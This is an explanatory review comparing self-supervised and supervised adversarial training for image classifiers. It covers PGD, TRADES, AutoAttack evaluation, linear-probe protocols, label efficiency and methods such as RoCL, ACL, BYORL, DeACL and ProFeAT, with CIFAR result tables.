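# Self-supervised versus supervised adversarial training: robust accuracy and label efficiency

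## What is being compared, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training methods aim to make an image classifier resistant to small, deliberate changes to its input. During training, an algorithm alters each image in roughly the most damaging way a fixed limit allows, then adjusts the network so that the altered image does less damage. In the original, supervised form, every training image has a class label such as "cat" or "truck". In the newer, self-supervised form, the network first learns from altered images without labels, and a researcher then uses labels to train a classifier on top of it.

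The main argument for self-supervised adversarial training is that it avoids the cost of labelling. Addepalli, Dey and Babu (2024) point out in *ProFeAT* that adversarial training needs much more data than ordinary training, and that people have to label that data. Unlabelled images are cheap. Published results disagree on whether training without labels makes a network less robust. This is partly because research groups attack their networks and attach the final classifier in different ways, so a robustness figure means little without those details.

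### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, even though the classifier labels the original correctly. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Gowal, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Robustness for the Low-Label, High-Data Regime*, trace the observation that classifiers can be fooled this way to two papers from 2013.

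*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual definition of an adversarial example. The definition uses an image x that the classifier correctly puts in class c, a measure of distance between images, and a limit ε (epsilon) on how far x can be changed, called the perturbation budget. The threat model is the set of all valid images within distance ε of x. An adversarial example is any image in that set that the classifier puts in a class other than c.

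Two distances are common. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between two such images is the largest change to any single number. With ε = 8/255, the standard limit for images of this size, an attacker may change every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With ε = 128/255, the ℓ2 limit used by Gowal and colleagues, an attacker may change one number by 128 steps or every number by about 2.3 steps.

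The ℓ2 budget is much milder than the ℓ∞ budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) counted 98 models on RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, under the ℓ∞ budget on the CIFAR-10 images described below. Their average robust accuracy was 53.44%, while the 20 models under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 averaged 76.36%. These are different sets of models, so the gap is not a clean measurement of the difference between the budgets, but it is large enough that ℓ2 and ℓ∞ figures should not be compared directly.

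### Madry-style training and the PGD attack

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L small. The loss is nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss on the image with the worst loss anywhere within the budget:

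minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the label, f is the network with weights θ, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network against that attack. If the inner maximization were solved exactly and the resulting loss were close to zero, no allowed perturbation could fool the network on those images.

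Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, that is, the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction. Under the ℓ∞ budget only the sign of the gradient counts.
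4. Project: pull any value that has moved by more than ε back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₖ), y)) )

For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 brightness scale. The training algorithm then updates the weights using the final perturbed image as if it were an ordinary one. Each step of the attack needs a forward and backward pass through the network, so adversarial training is slow. It typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training, according to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019).

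One reason to trust PGD, though it is a crude search, is that its final loss depends little on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around single images. The runs ended in different places, but their final losses clustered tightly, and hardly any were much higher than the rest. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images after ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered that accuracy by about eight percentage points.

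### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues started from the observation that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the image as it stands (natural error), or it may get the image right while a decision boundary runs within ε of it (boundary error). The robust error is exactly the sum of the two. Madry-style training puts both into a single loss. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues built on the decomposition, gives each its own term:

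cross-entropy( p(x), y ) + β · max over allowed x′ of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) )

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network assigns to the clean image, and p(x′) is the list for a perturbed version. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p(x) · log( p(x) / p(x′) ). It is zero when the two lists are the same and grows as they differ more. Zhang and colleagues wrote the weight as 1/λ and used a general loss in the second term. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, and most others use KL for that term and β for the weight. Some papers, such as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), reverse the order of the two lists, and Zhang and colleagues allow either order.

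The attack inside TRADES is again PGD, but it maximizes the divergence instead of the cross-entropy. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the clean image, so the algorithm adds a little random noise before the first step to give PGD a direction to move in.

To illustrate what β does, suppose there are only three classes and two networks give the following made-up probabilities for a photograph of a cat (all logarithms are natural).

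| | Clean: cat, dog, frog | Perturbed: cat, dog, frog | Cross-entropy | KL | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.223 | 0.280 | 0.503 | 1.901 |
| Network B | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.39, 0.11 | 0.511 | 0.021 | 0.532 | 0.638 |

For network A, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.80 = 0.223. The divergence is 0.80 · ln(0.80/0.45) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.50) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.05), which comes to 0.460 − 0.181 + 0 = 0.280 after rounding. Network A's prediction on the clean image is confident, but the attack changes it to "dog". Network B is less confident but predicts "cat" both times. With β = 1, the loss is slightly lower for A. With β = 6, B's loss is a third of A's. The two losses are equal at a β of about 1.1, and above that value training favours B.

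Real networks follow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a range of values for the weight β and tested it with 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031, slightly under 8/255. At β = 0.1 it scored 91.31% on clean images and 26.53% under attack. At β = 1 it scored 87.01% and 44.68%, and at β = 5, 81.72% and 50.64%. Any comparison with TRADES therefore depends on the choice of β. At the usual value of 6, a larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 84.92% on clean images and 56.61% under the same attack.

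### Where the labels enter

Madry-style training needs the label y for both of its steps. The attack changes the pixels in whichever direction lowers the probability of the correct class, and the loss that updates the weights is also computed from y.

TRADES uses the label only in the first term of its loss. If the photograph in the example had been labelled "dog", the first term for network A would have risen from 0.223 to −ln 0.15 = 1.897, but the second term would have stayed at 0.280 and the perturbation would have been the same. TRADES therefore doesn't need true labels to craft its adversarial examples. Luo, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, write that supervised adversarial training does need them, which is true of the Madry-style training they use as their baseline but not of TRADES. Zhang and colleagues noted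 that one could estimate the second term on unlabelled images.

Supervised and self-supervised adversarial training are therefore more alike than their names suggest, because the part of TRADES that produces the robustness doesn't use labels. The labels stop the network from satisfying that part in a useless way. A network that returns the same probabilities for every image has a divergence of zero, and no attack can change its output. In a toy problem, Zhang and colleagues found that the TRADES solution approaches such a constant classifier as β grows without limit. Gowal and colleagues encountered the same problem in label-free training, where an encoder that gives every image the same features is perfectly robust. A label-free method has to replace the label-based first term of TRADES, usually with a requirement that an image's features match those of another version of it.

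### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. An image the network gets wrong before any attack counts as wrong in both, so robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Measuring true robust accuracy would require finding the exact worst case for every image. Actual attacks miss some adversarial examples, so every measured figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. For several years the standard test was PGD, which Croce and Hein showed could overestimate robust accuracy by a wide margin.

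Croce and Hein traced the problem to PGD's fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. If the step size is poorly chosen, the loss levels off after a few steps, and running more does not help. The cross-entropy loss causes trouble when a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero and PGD cannot use it. Multiplying all of a network's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein took a published CIFAR-10 model on which the gradient vanished for almost every pixel value, divided its outputs by a constant, and got a far more accurate estimate of its robustness from the same PGD attack. This kind of problem is called gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradient does not lead to them.

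Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, which does not change when someone rescales the outputs. It aims in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision.
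- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 per image, and uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The random search is included to catch gradient masking, because it doesn't use gradients and so can't be misled by bad ones. The attacks are run without tuning, so researchers have little room to test their own defence too weakly by accident.

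Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. The Madry-style network fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES WideResNet-34-10 from 56.43% (under PGD with 1,000 steps) to 53.08%. So the conjecture that PGD is close to the strongest possible gradient attack held up fairly well for the networks that prompted it. It failed for defences by other researchers, including one from 2019 that fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

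PGD's main flaw for comparing supervised and self-supervised training is that its error varies between methods. Addepalli and colleagues report results under both PGD and AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using a linear classifier on a frozen network in every case. TRADES drops from 49.35% under 20-step PGD to 47.60% under AutoAttack. RoCL, a label-free method from 2020, drops from 39.54% to 23.38%. AdvCL, a 2021 method that trains without CIFAR labels but uses a network pretrained on ImageNet photos, drops from 50.45% to 42.57%. AdvCL therefore ranks about one point ahead of TRADES under PGD but five points behind it under AutoAttack.

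Supervised adversarial training can also produce gradient masking, which makes a model look more robust under PGD than it is. Li and colleagues trained TRADES on CIFAR-100 several times with identical settings (β = 3) and different random seeds. One run scored 24.41% under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is normal. Another scored 28.72% and 10.42%, so choosing between the two by PGD would have selected the model with about half the AutoAttack accuracy. At these settings, 7 in 10 runs showed signs of masking. None did at β = 6 with the same batch size, so the usual TRADES baseline is probably safe, but baselines with a low β are worth checking for masking.

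AutoAttack accuracy is still only an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy. Croce and Hein proposed the attack as a minimum test, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that RobustBench also lists the best known accuracy for cases where another attack does better. Bunzel's July 2026 survey still relies on AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the survey, a very large WideResNet-94-16, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. Most comparisons of supervised and self-supervised training use far smaller networks and report robust accuracies between the high thirties and low fifties in percent.

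### Three ways to test a pretrained encoder

Self-supervised training produces an encoder e, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector. To measure the encoder's robust accuracy, a researcher has to add a classifier and train it with labels. There are three common ways to do this.

| Protocol | Encoder | Classifier | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
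| Standard linear probe | frozen | one linear layer, trained | clean, with labels |
| Adversarial linear probe | frozen | one linear layer, trained | perturbed, with labels |
| Adversarial full fine-tuning | trained further, from the pretrained weights | trained | perturbed, with labels |

Luo and colleagues abbreviate the three as SLF, ALF and AFF. In the notation of Gowal and colleagues, both probes fit the weights W and offsets b of a classifier W·e(x) + b. The standard probe minimises the plain loss on x. The adversarial probe minimises the worst loss over x + δ, which is the Madry objective with only W and b trainable. At test time the attack always runs against the whole network, including both encoder and classifier.

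With a standard linear probe, any robustness must come from the encoder, because the classifier is trained only on clean images. A non-robust encoder cannot do well on either the standard or the adversarial linear probe. Addepalli and colleagues took a WideResNet-34-10 with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, froze all but the last layer, trained that layer adversarially, and got a robust accuracy of 0%. When they fine-tuned all of an adversarially trained network on clean images, its robustness disappeared, which is presumably why nobody uses standard full fine-tuning as a fourth protocol.

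Adversarial full fine-tuning is supervised adversarial training with a better starting point, so the score reflects both the pretraining and the fine-tuning. Addepalli and colleagues acknowledge its practical relevance but leave it out of their main comparison, because it changes the encoder a great deal and the outcome depends on the number of epochs, the learning rate and the trade-off weight. This seems right for comparing encoders, though someone who has the labels and wants the most robust classifier will fine-tune anyway. The same encoder's score can differ by several points between protocols, so every score should be reported with its protocol.

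For a fair comparison, Addepalli and colleagues also replace the classifier of their supervised TRADES network with a new linear layer trained on clean images. The resulting ResNet-18 scores 47.60% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Luo and colleagues' Madry-style supervised ResNet-18 scores 46.23% under the same probe and attack. A label-free method scoring between those figures would outperform only the second supervised baseline, so the conclusion would depend on which paper's baseline was used.

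### Datasets, networks and label efficiency

Nearly all of the evidence comes from three small datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. STL-10 has ten classes and larger images (96 × 96 pixels, which some groups shrink). It has only 5,000 labelled training images, plus 100,000 unlabelled ones.

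Two networks recur in these comparisons. ResNet-18 is a convolutional network with 18 layers and shortcut connections between them. Bunzel reports that it reaches 93.02% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design, and Zhang and colleagues report 95.29% for it. The two are about two points apart on clean images, but size matters more under attack. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could fail to learn anything and gave every image the same class. A result on ResNet-18 may therefore not carry over to the larger network.

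Label efficiency is the robust accuracy that a method reaches with a given label budget, meaning the number or share of training images whose labels it may use. On CIFAR-10, a 1% budget is 500 labels, or about 50 per class, and a 10% budget is 5,000. One method is more label-efficient than another at a given budget if it reaches higher robust accuracy under the same attack. Which method is more label-efficient can change with the budget, so a claim of label efficiency needs to include the budget.

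A label budget limits only the number of labels. With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, a self-supervised method can still train its encoder on all 50,000 images, and Gowal and colleagues add further unlabelled images from another collection. A supervised method must either discard the unlabelled images or give them substitute labels, usually pseudo-labels. To produce these, a classifier trained on the few labelled images predicts the class of each remaining one, and adversarial training treats the predictions as correct. For small budgets, supervised training with pseudo-labels is the fair comparison, since both methods then use the same images. Some methods also benefit from labels outside the budget. AdvCL uses no CIFAR-10 labels in pretraining, but its pseudo-labels depend on an ImageNet network, which a CIFAR-10 label budget does not count. Luo and colleagues list that version separately from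 one without the network.

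## How can a network be made robust without labels?

Without labels, a method needs another way to stop the network from giving every image the same output. RoCL and ACL use the other images in the training batch, and BYORL uses a slowly changing copy of the network. DeACL and ProFeAT use a second network already trained on clean images.

### Contrastive training: RoCL and ACL

RoCL and ACL both add an attack to SimCLR, a 2020 method for ordinary self-supervised learning. SimCLR makes two random variations of each image, called views, by cropping, flipping and changing the colours. The encoder turns each view into a feature vector, and a small network called the projector turns that into another vector, z. Training makes the two z vectors from the same image point in similar directions, and separates them from the z vectors of other images. After training, researchers discard the projector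 and keep the encoder.

The measure of direction is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For a view a, its partner b and the views i of other images (the negatives), the loss is

InfoNCE(a, b) = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, b)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a, i)/τ) ) ]

where s is the cosine similarity of the z vectors and τ, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. This is the cross-entropy for an invented task, which is to pick out a's partner from a line-up that includes the negatives.

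In a made-up example with τ = 0.5, view a has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 to two negatives, which gives a loss of −ln(6.05/7.94) = 0.27. If an attack on view a lowers its similarity to the partner to 0.3 and raises its similarity to the first negative to 0.6, the loss rises to −ln(1.82/5.81) = 1.16, and the network now matches view a to the wrong image. An encoder that gives every image the same vector has a similarity of 1 for every pair and a loss of ln 3 = 1.10, so the negatives penalize this useless solution.

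RoCL, the method that Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020) introduced in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, handles each image x as follows.

1. Make two views, t(x) and t′(x).
2. Run PGD on t(x) within the budget ε to raise its InfoNCE loss against t′(x) and the negatives. The result is a perturbed view, t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ.
3. Update the encoder and projector to lower

InfoNCE( t(x), {t′(x), t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ} ) + λ · InfoNCE( t(x)ᵃᵈᵛ, t′(x) )

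The first term pulls the clean view towards both its clean partner and its own perturbed version, which acts as a second partner. The exponentials for these two partners are summed wherever the formula above has a single exponential for the partner. The second term, weighted by λ, pulls the perturbed view towards the clean partner.

Kim and colleagues call the attack "instance-wise" because it makes the network confuse one image with another instead of one class with another. As explained above, TRADES doesn't need class labels to generate its attacks, although they write that it does.

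ACL comes from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They tried perturbing both views and perturbing only one, and got the best results from a "dual stream" that uses four:

1. Make two clean views, x₁ and x₂.
2. Run PGD on both together to raise the InfoNCE loss between x₁ + δ₁ and x₂ + δ₂.
3. Update the weights to lower InfoNCE(x₁, x₂) + α · InfoNCE(x₁ + δ₁, x₂ + δ₂), with α = 1 by default.

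RoCL compares clean views with perturbed ones, while ACL compares clean views with each other and perturbed views with each other. In ACL, only shared weights connect the two comparisons.

The clean and perturbed streams share every weight except those for batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales each feature using its mean and variance over the current batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. Clean and perturbed images produce different means and variances, and Jiang and colleagues found that using a single set of parameters for both harmed training. ACL therefore keeps one set for clean images and another for perturbed images. The finished encoder uses the perturbed-image set for both kinds of input because this gives higher robust accuracy.

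### Bootstrapped training: BYORL

BYORL, the method of Gowal and colleagues, does without negatives. It builds on BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), a 2020 method that trains one network to predict the output of another. The online network has an encoder, a projector and a further small network, the predictor. The target network has only an encoder and a projector, with the same architecture but its own weights. Gradient descent changes only the online weights θ. After each step, the target weights ξ move a little towards them:

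ξ ← mξ + (1 − m)θ

The decay rate m rises from 0.996 to 1 during training, so each step at first moves the target weights 0.4% of the way toward the online weights, and by the end the target stops changing. One training step runs as follows.

1. Make two views, v and v′, of the same image.
2. Pass v′ through the target network, unperturbed, to get the projection z′.
3. Run PGD on v to lower the cosine similarity between the online prediction q(v + δ) and z′.
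4. Update θ to lower 2 − 2 · cos( q(v + δ), z′ ).
5. Swap the two views, repeat, and add the two losses.

In symbols, under the ℓ∞ budget each step of the attack is

δₖ₊₁ = Π( δₖ − α · sign(∇ cos(q(v + δₖ), z′)) )

(The published formula has a plus sign before α, which would raise the similarity instead of lowering it.)

This loss does not explicitly penalise an encoder that gives the same output for every image, so Gowal and colleagues rely on the slow target to prevent that. They tried and rejected two variants. In the first, they ran the attack through the target network. The online network then received only clean images, so its batch-normalisation statistics did not reflect perturbed ones, and training became less stable. In the second, they passed both clean and perturbed views through the online network and rewarded agreement between the two predictions, as the second term of TRADES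 does. This increased the risk of collapse to a constant output.

Gowal and colleagues chose BYOL partly because contrastive methods need large batches, which take a lot of compute when every image needs an attack. But they and Jiang and colleagues both trained on CIFAR-10 with batches of 512. Their methods differ more clearly in the strength of the attack. ACL uses 5 PGD steps in pretraining. When Gowal and colleagues tried 5 ordinary PGD steps in BYORL, the encoder had about 1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 43% with 40 steps. Both results are for a ResNet-34 of double width, tested with a mix of strong attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255. They attribute the low accuracy with 5 steps to gradient masking. BYORL's standard setting is 40 steps of AutoAttack's Auto-PGD.

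### Distillation from a clean teacher: DeACL and ProFeAT

RoCL, ACL and BYORL learn useful features and robustness at the same time. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, propose learning them one after the other, arguing that the two need opposite settings. Self-supervised learning works best with strong augmentation (large random changes to the image) and a small weight decay (a penalty on large weights). Adversarial training works best with weak augmentation and a larger weight decay, so a method that does both at once has to compromise on these settings.

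Their method, DeACL, has two stages:

1. Train a teacher T with SimCLR on clean images for 1,000 epochs, then freeze it. The teacher has good features but no robustness.
2. Copy the teacher's weights into a student S. For each image x, run 5-step PGD to find an x′ whose student features point as far as possible from the teacher's features for x. Then update the student to lower

−cos( S(x), T(x) ) − λ · cos( S(x′), S(x) ), with λ = 2

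The first term trains the student to match the teacher on clean images, and the second trains it to keep its features the same under attack. Only the student is tested afterwards. Training one network to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation.

The teacher learned through SimCLR to tell individual images apart, not to sort them into classes or resist attacks. Addepalli and colleagues argue that forcing the student to match the teacher's features closely therefore suppresses information that a robust classifier would need. ProFeAT, their extension of DeACL, adds the teacher's frozen SimCLR projector to both networks, so the student can match the teacher after projection while its underlying features differ.

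With the subscript f for features and p for the projector's output, the losses for one image are

Feature layer: L_f = −[ cos( T_f(x), S_f(x) ) + β · cos( S_f(x), S_f(x′) ) ]

Projector layer: L_p = −[ cos( T_p(x), S_p(x) ) + β · cos( S_p(x), S_p(x′) ) ]

Total: ½ · (L_f + L_p)

Addepalli and colleagues would have preferred a simpler division, with the matching term only at the projector and the stability term only at the features, since the final classifier uses the features. When they tried it, the result was either a network without robustness or collapsed features. So they kept both terms at both layers. The training attack does follow the simpler division. It looks for the x′ that minimises

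cos( T_p(x), S_p(x′) ) + cos( S_f(x), S_f(x′) )

ProFeAT also gives the student strongly augmented images and the teacher weakly augmented ones, so that the attacks are more varied but the teacher's targets stay reliable.

The two groups reached different conclusions about whether a projector helps. Zhang and colleagues found that adding one to DeACL's second stage lowered both clean and robust accuracy with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, while Addepalli and colleagues found that it helped with the larger WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-100. The difference may be partly because Addepalli and colleagues reuse the teacher's projector and also keep losses at the feature layer. In a simpler test with a new, trainable projector and losses only at its output, standard linear probing showed that clean accuracy rose by almost seven points and robust accuracy fell by about half a point under GAMA, a faster attack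 that closely approximates AutoAttack. A projector on its own therefore seems to help mainly with clean images.

### The distillation loss beside TRADES

Zhang and colleagues modelled DeACL's loss on TRADES, and the two match almost term by term.

| | TRADES | DeACL | ProFeAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the clean image | class label y | teacher's features T(x) | teacher's features and their projection |
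| Clean term | cross-entropy( p(x), y ) | −cos( S(x), T(x) ) | the same, at both layers |
| Stability term | KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) | −cos( S(x′), S(x) ) | the same, at both layers |
| Weight on stability | β, usually 6 | λ = 2 | β |
| The attack moves x′ away from | the network's own clean prediction | the teacher's features | the teacher's projection and the student's own clean features |

The stability term has the same purpose in every column and never uses labels. In the clean term, the teacher's feature vector replaces the label. The network has to reproduce this vector, which is fixed for each image and differs between images. The weights are not comparable between columns because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, while the KL divergence has no upper limit.

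A made-up example shows how the teacher prevents collapse. Suppose a student's clean features have a similarity of 0.85 to the teacher's, and its perturbed features have a similarity of 0.95 to its clean ones. With λ = 2, its loss is −0.85 − 1.90 = −2.75. A student that returns one fixed vector for every image has a perturbed-to-clean similarity of 1, but that vector cannot match the teacher on every image. If its average similarity to the teacher is 0.30, its loss is −0.30 − 2.00 = −2.30, which is worse. The two losses are equal at λ = 11, and above that the constant student has the lower loss, much as in TRADES with a very large β.

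DeACL's teacher is frozen and cannot collapse, so DeACL can use a stability term that caused trouble in BYORL. BYORL's target is a moving average of the online network, so if the online network collapses, the target does too. Zhang and colleagues tested whether DeACL's second stage needed negatives as extra protection against collapse and found that adding them lowered accuracy considerably.

DeACL differs from TRADES in its attack, which is closer to the Madry-style one. A Madry-style attack moves an image away from its correct label, and DeACL uses the teacher's features as that label. The difference probably matters little, because when Addepalli and colleagues added the TRADES-style part to DeACL's attack, robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose by only 0.1 points (WideResNet-34-10, standard linear probe, GAMA).

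A more important difference is how much class information the targets contain. Every cat in CIFAR-10 has the same label, so TRADES trains the network to treat all cats alike. DeACL's teacher produces a separate feature vector for each photograph, so two cats have similar features in the student only if they already do in the teacher. The student therefore depends on how well the teacher, an ordinary self-supervised network, groups the classes.

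### Pseudo-labels in AdvCL and DynACL++

Two methods try to supply the missing class information by clustering. Both do supervised adversarial training on the cluster labels, and neither uses the true labels in its loss.

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvCL. Its contrastive part extends InfoNCE to four views of each image. Two are the usual augmented views. The third is the original image plus a perturbation chosen to raise the loss. RoCL and ACL instead perturb augmented views, which may show only a small part of the image, whereas a real attacker perturbs the whole image. The fourth view contains only the image's high-frequency content (fine detail and edges). The algorithm takes the image's Fourier transform, removes everything within a fixed distance of the centre of the spectrum,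 and transforms back.

The clustering part works as follows.

1. Before training, pass every unlabelled image through a separate network that someone has already trained.
2. Sort the resulting features into K clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points, and use each image's cluster number as its label.
3. During training, add a Madry-style loss on these cluster labels to the contrastive loss. The main version averages this over five values of K, from 2 to 500.

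In the main version of AdvCL, Fan and colleagues trained the separate network on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, using SimCLR, which uses no labels. AdvCL therefore gets extra images from ImageNet but no human labels, although Luo and colleagues refer to its "ImageNet labels".

It is unclear how much ImageNet's images help. Fan and colleagues tested several networks for the clustering step, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a standard linear probe and 20-step PGD. Robust accuracy was 48.89% without clustering. With ten clusters, it was 50.10% when the clusters came from a SimCLR network trained on CIFAR-10, 50.12% with a SimCLR network trained on ImageNet, and 50.16% with a network trained on ImageNet with class labels. On these figures, neither ImageNet's images nor its labels made any real difference.

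Luo and colleagues got a very different result when they reran AdvCL without ImageNet. It scored 37.46% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.57% with ImageNet. PGD could have hidden such a gap, but a different attack cannot explain why clean accuracy was also far lower in their rerun, at 73.23%, than the 80.34% Fan and colleagues reported for the equivalent setup. The 42.57% is also identical to the figure Fan and colleagues published, so Luo and colleagues may have compared their rerun with a copied number. The five-point gap is therefore weak evidence that AdvCL depends on ImageNet.

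DynACL++, by Luo and colleagues, needs no outside network. It starts with DynACL, a version of ACL that weakens the augmentation as training proceeds, and then adds a short final phase:

1. Extract features with the batch-normalisation branch for clean images, and cluster them with k-means.
2. Freeze the branch for perturbed images and train a linear classifier on it to predict the cluster numbers.
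3. Unfreeze the encoder and train everything with TRADES on the cluster numbers, for about 25 epochs.

The last step trains the network with TRADES, using each image's cluster number in place of a label, so the network learns to treat the images in a cluster alike. Whether the clusters correspond to real classes, such as cats and trucks, depends on the earlier training.

### Labels used for tuning and stopping

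None of these methods uses true class labels in its pretraining loss. Researchers still use labels to choose settings, because they usually compare two label-free encoders by training a classifier on each with labels and seeing which scores higher.

For DeACL, Zhang and colleagues compared weight decay, augmentation, the projector and the use of negatives in this way. Across the six weight decay values they tried, AutoAttack accuracy ranged from 24.80% to 45.31% (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard linear probe), and they used the best one. Someone without labels could have chosen the same value, since it was already known to be the best for supervised adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but that knowledge also came from labelled experiments.

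DynACL++ was less sensitive, but it scored so close to the supervised baseline that small differences matter. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.46%, compared with 46.23% for the supervised Madry-style baseline (ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, standard linear probe). The method weakens the augmentation in steps. Luo and colleagues tried four intervals between steps, from 1 to 100 epochs, and DynACL++ beat the baseline only at 50 epochs, the interval they used. The score in that comparison is the same 46.46% reported as the headline result, so the comparison seems to have used the test images. The published table doesn't show whether they chose the interval from these scores or checked it afterwards.

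Researchers also didn't always choose the setting with the best labelled score. Gowal and colleagues reported that weaker colour changes would have raised BYORL's robust accuracy by 0.34 points, but didn't switch to them. Addepalli and colleagues weighted ProFeAT's two layers equally after finding that accuracy hardly changed for weights between 0.25 and 0.75.

When all labels are available, this kind of tuning is fair to supervised training, because researchers tune supervised baselines on labels too. It is therefore also fair for Jiang and colleagues to fine-tune ACL with every label and keep the version that is most robust on held-out validation images. With a small label budget, however, validation labels can outnumber the labels in the budget. Gowal and colleagues use 1,024 labelled validation images to decide when to stop training their linear classifiers. At their 1% budget, the classifier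 trains on only 500 labelled images, so the experiment uses 1,524 labels, or about 3% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

They gave their pseudo-labelling baseline the same validation images, which probably helped it more than they helped BYORL. They report that linear classifiers on a frozen BYORL encoder barely overfit and hardly need early stopping, while supervised adversarial training loses a lot of robustness without it. Leaving the validation labels out of the count therefore makes both methods look more label-efficient than they are, but is unlikely to have biased the comparison in favour of BYORL.

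## How large is the gap when all labels are available?

When the final classifier can use every training label, the best label-free methods come close to TRADES in robust accuracy but usually have lower clean accuracy. The exception is ProFeAT on a large network, which scores slightly higher than TRADES on both. Most of this evidence comes from one 2024 comparison by Addepalli and colleagues, and its margins are small enough that a different attack, supervised baseline or set of training images could reverse them.

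### Results on ResNet-18

The table gives accuracies in percent for ResNet-18 under the standard linear probe. Robust accuracy is measured under AutoAttack at ℓ∞ 8/255. TRADES gets the same probe as the other methods, with a new linear layer replacing its own classifier. AP-DPE is a 2020 method that combines several invented tasks, such as solving jigsaw puzzles and recognising rotations.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
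|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (supervised) | 83.74 | 47.60 | 59.07 | 23.14 |
| DeACL, rerun | 80.05 | 48.15 | 51.53 | 21.91 |
| ProFeAT | 81.68 | 47.02 | 53.47 | 22.61 |
| DynACL++ | 79.81 | 46.46 | 52.26 | 20.05 |
| DeACL, as first published | 80.17 | 45.31 | 52.79 | 20.34 |
| DynACL | 77.41 | 45.04 | 45.73 | 19.25 |
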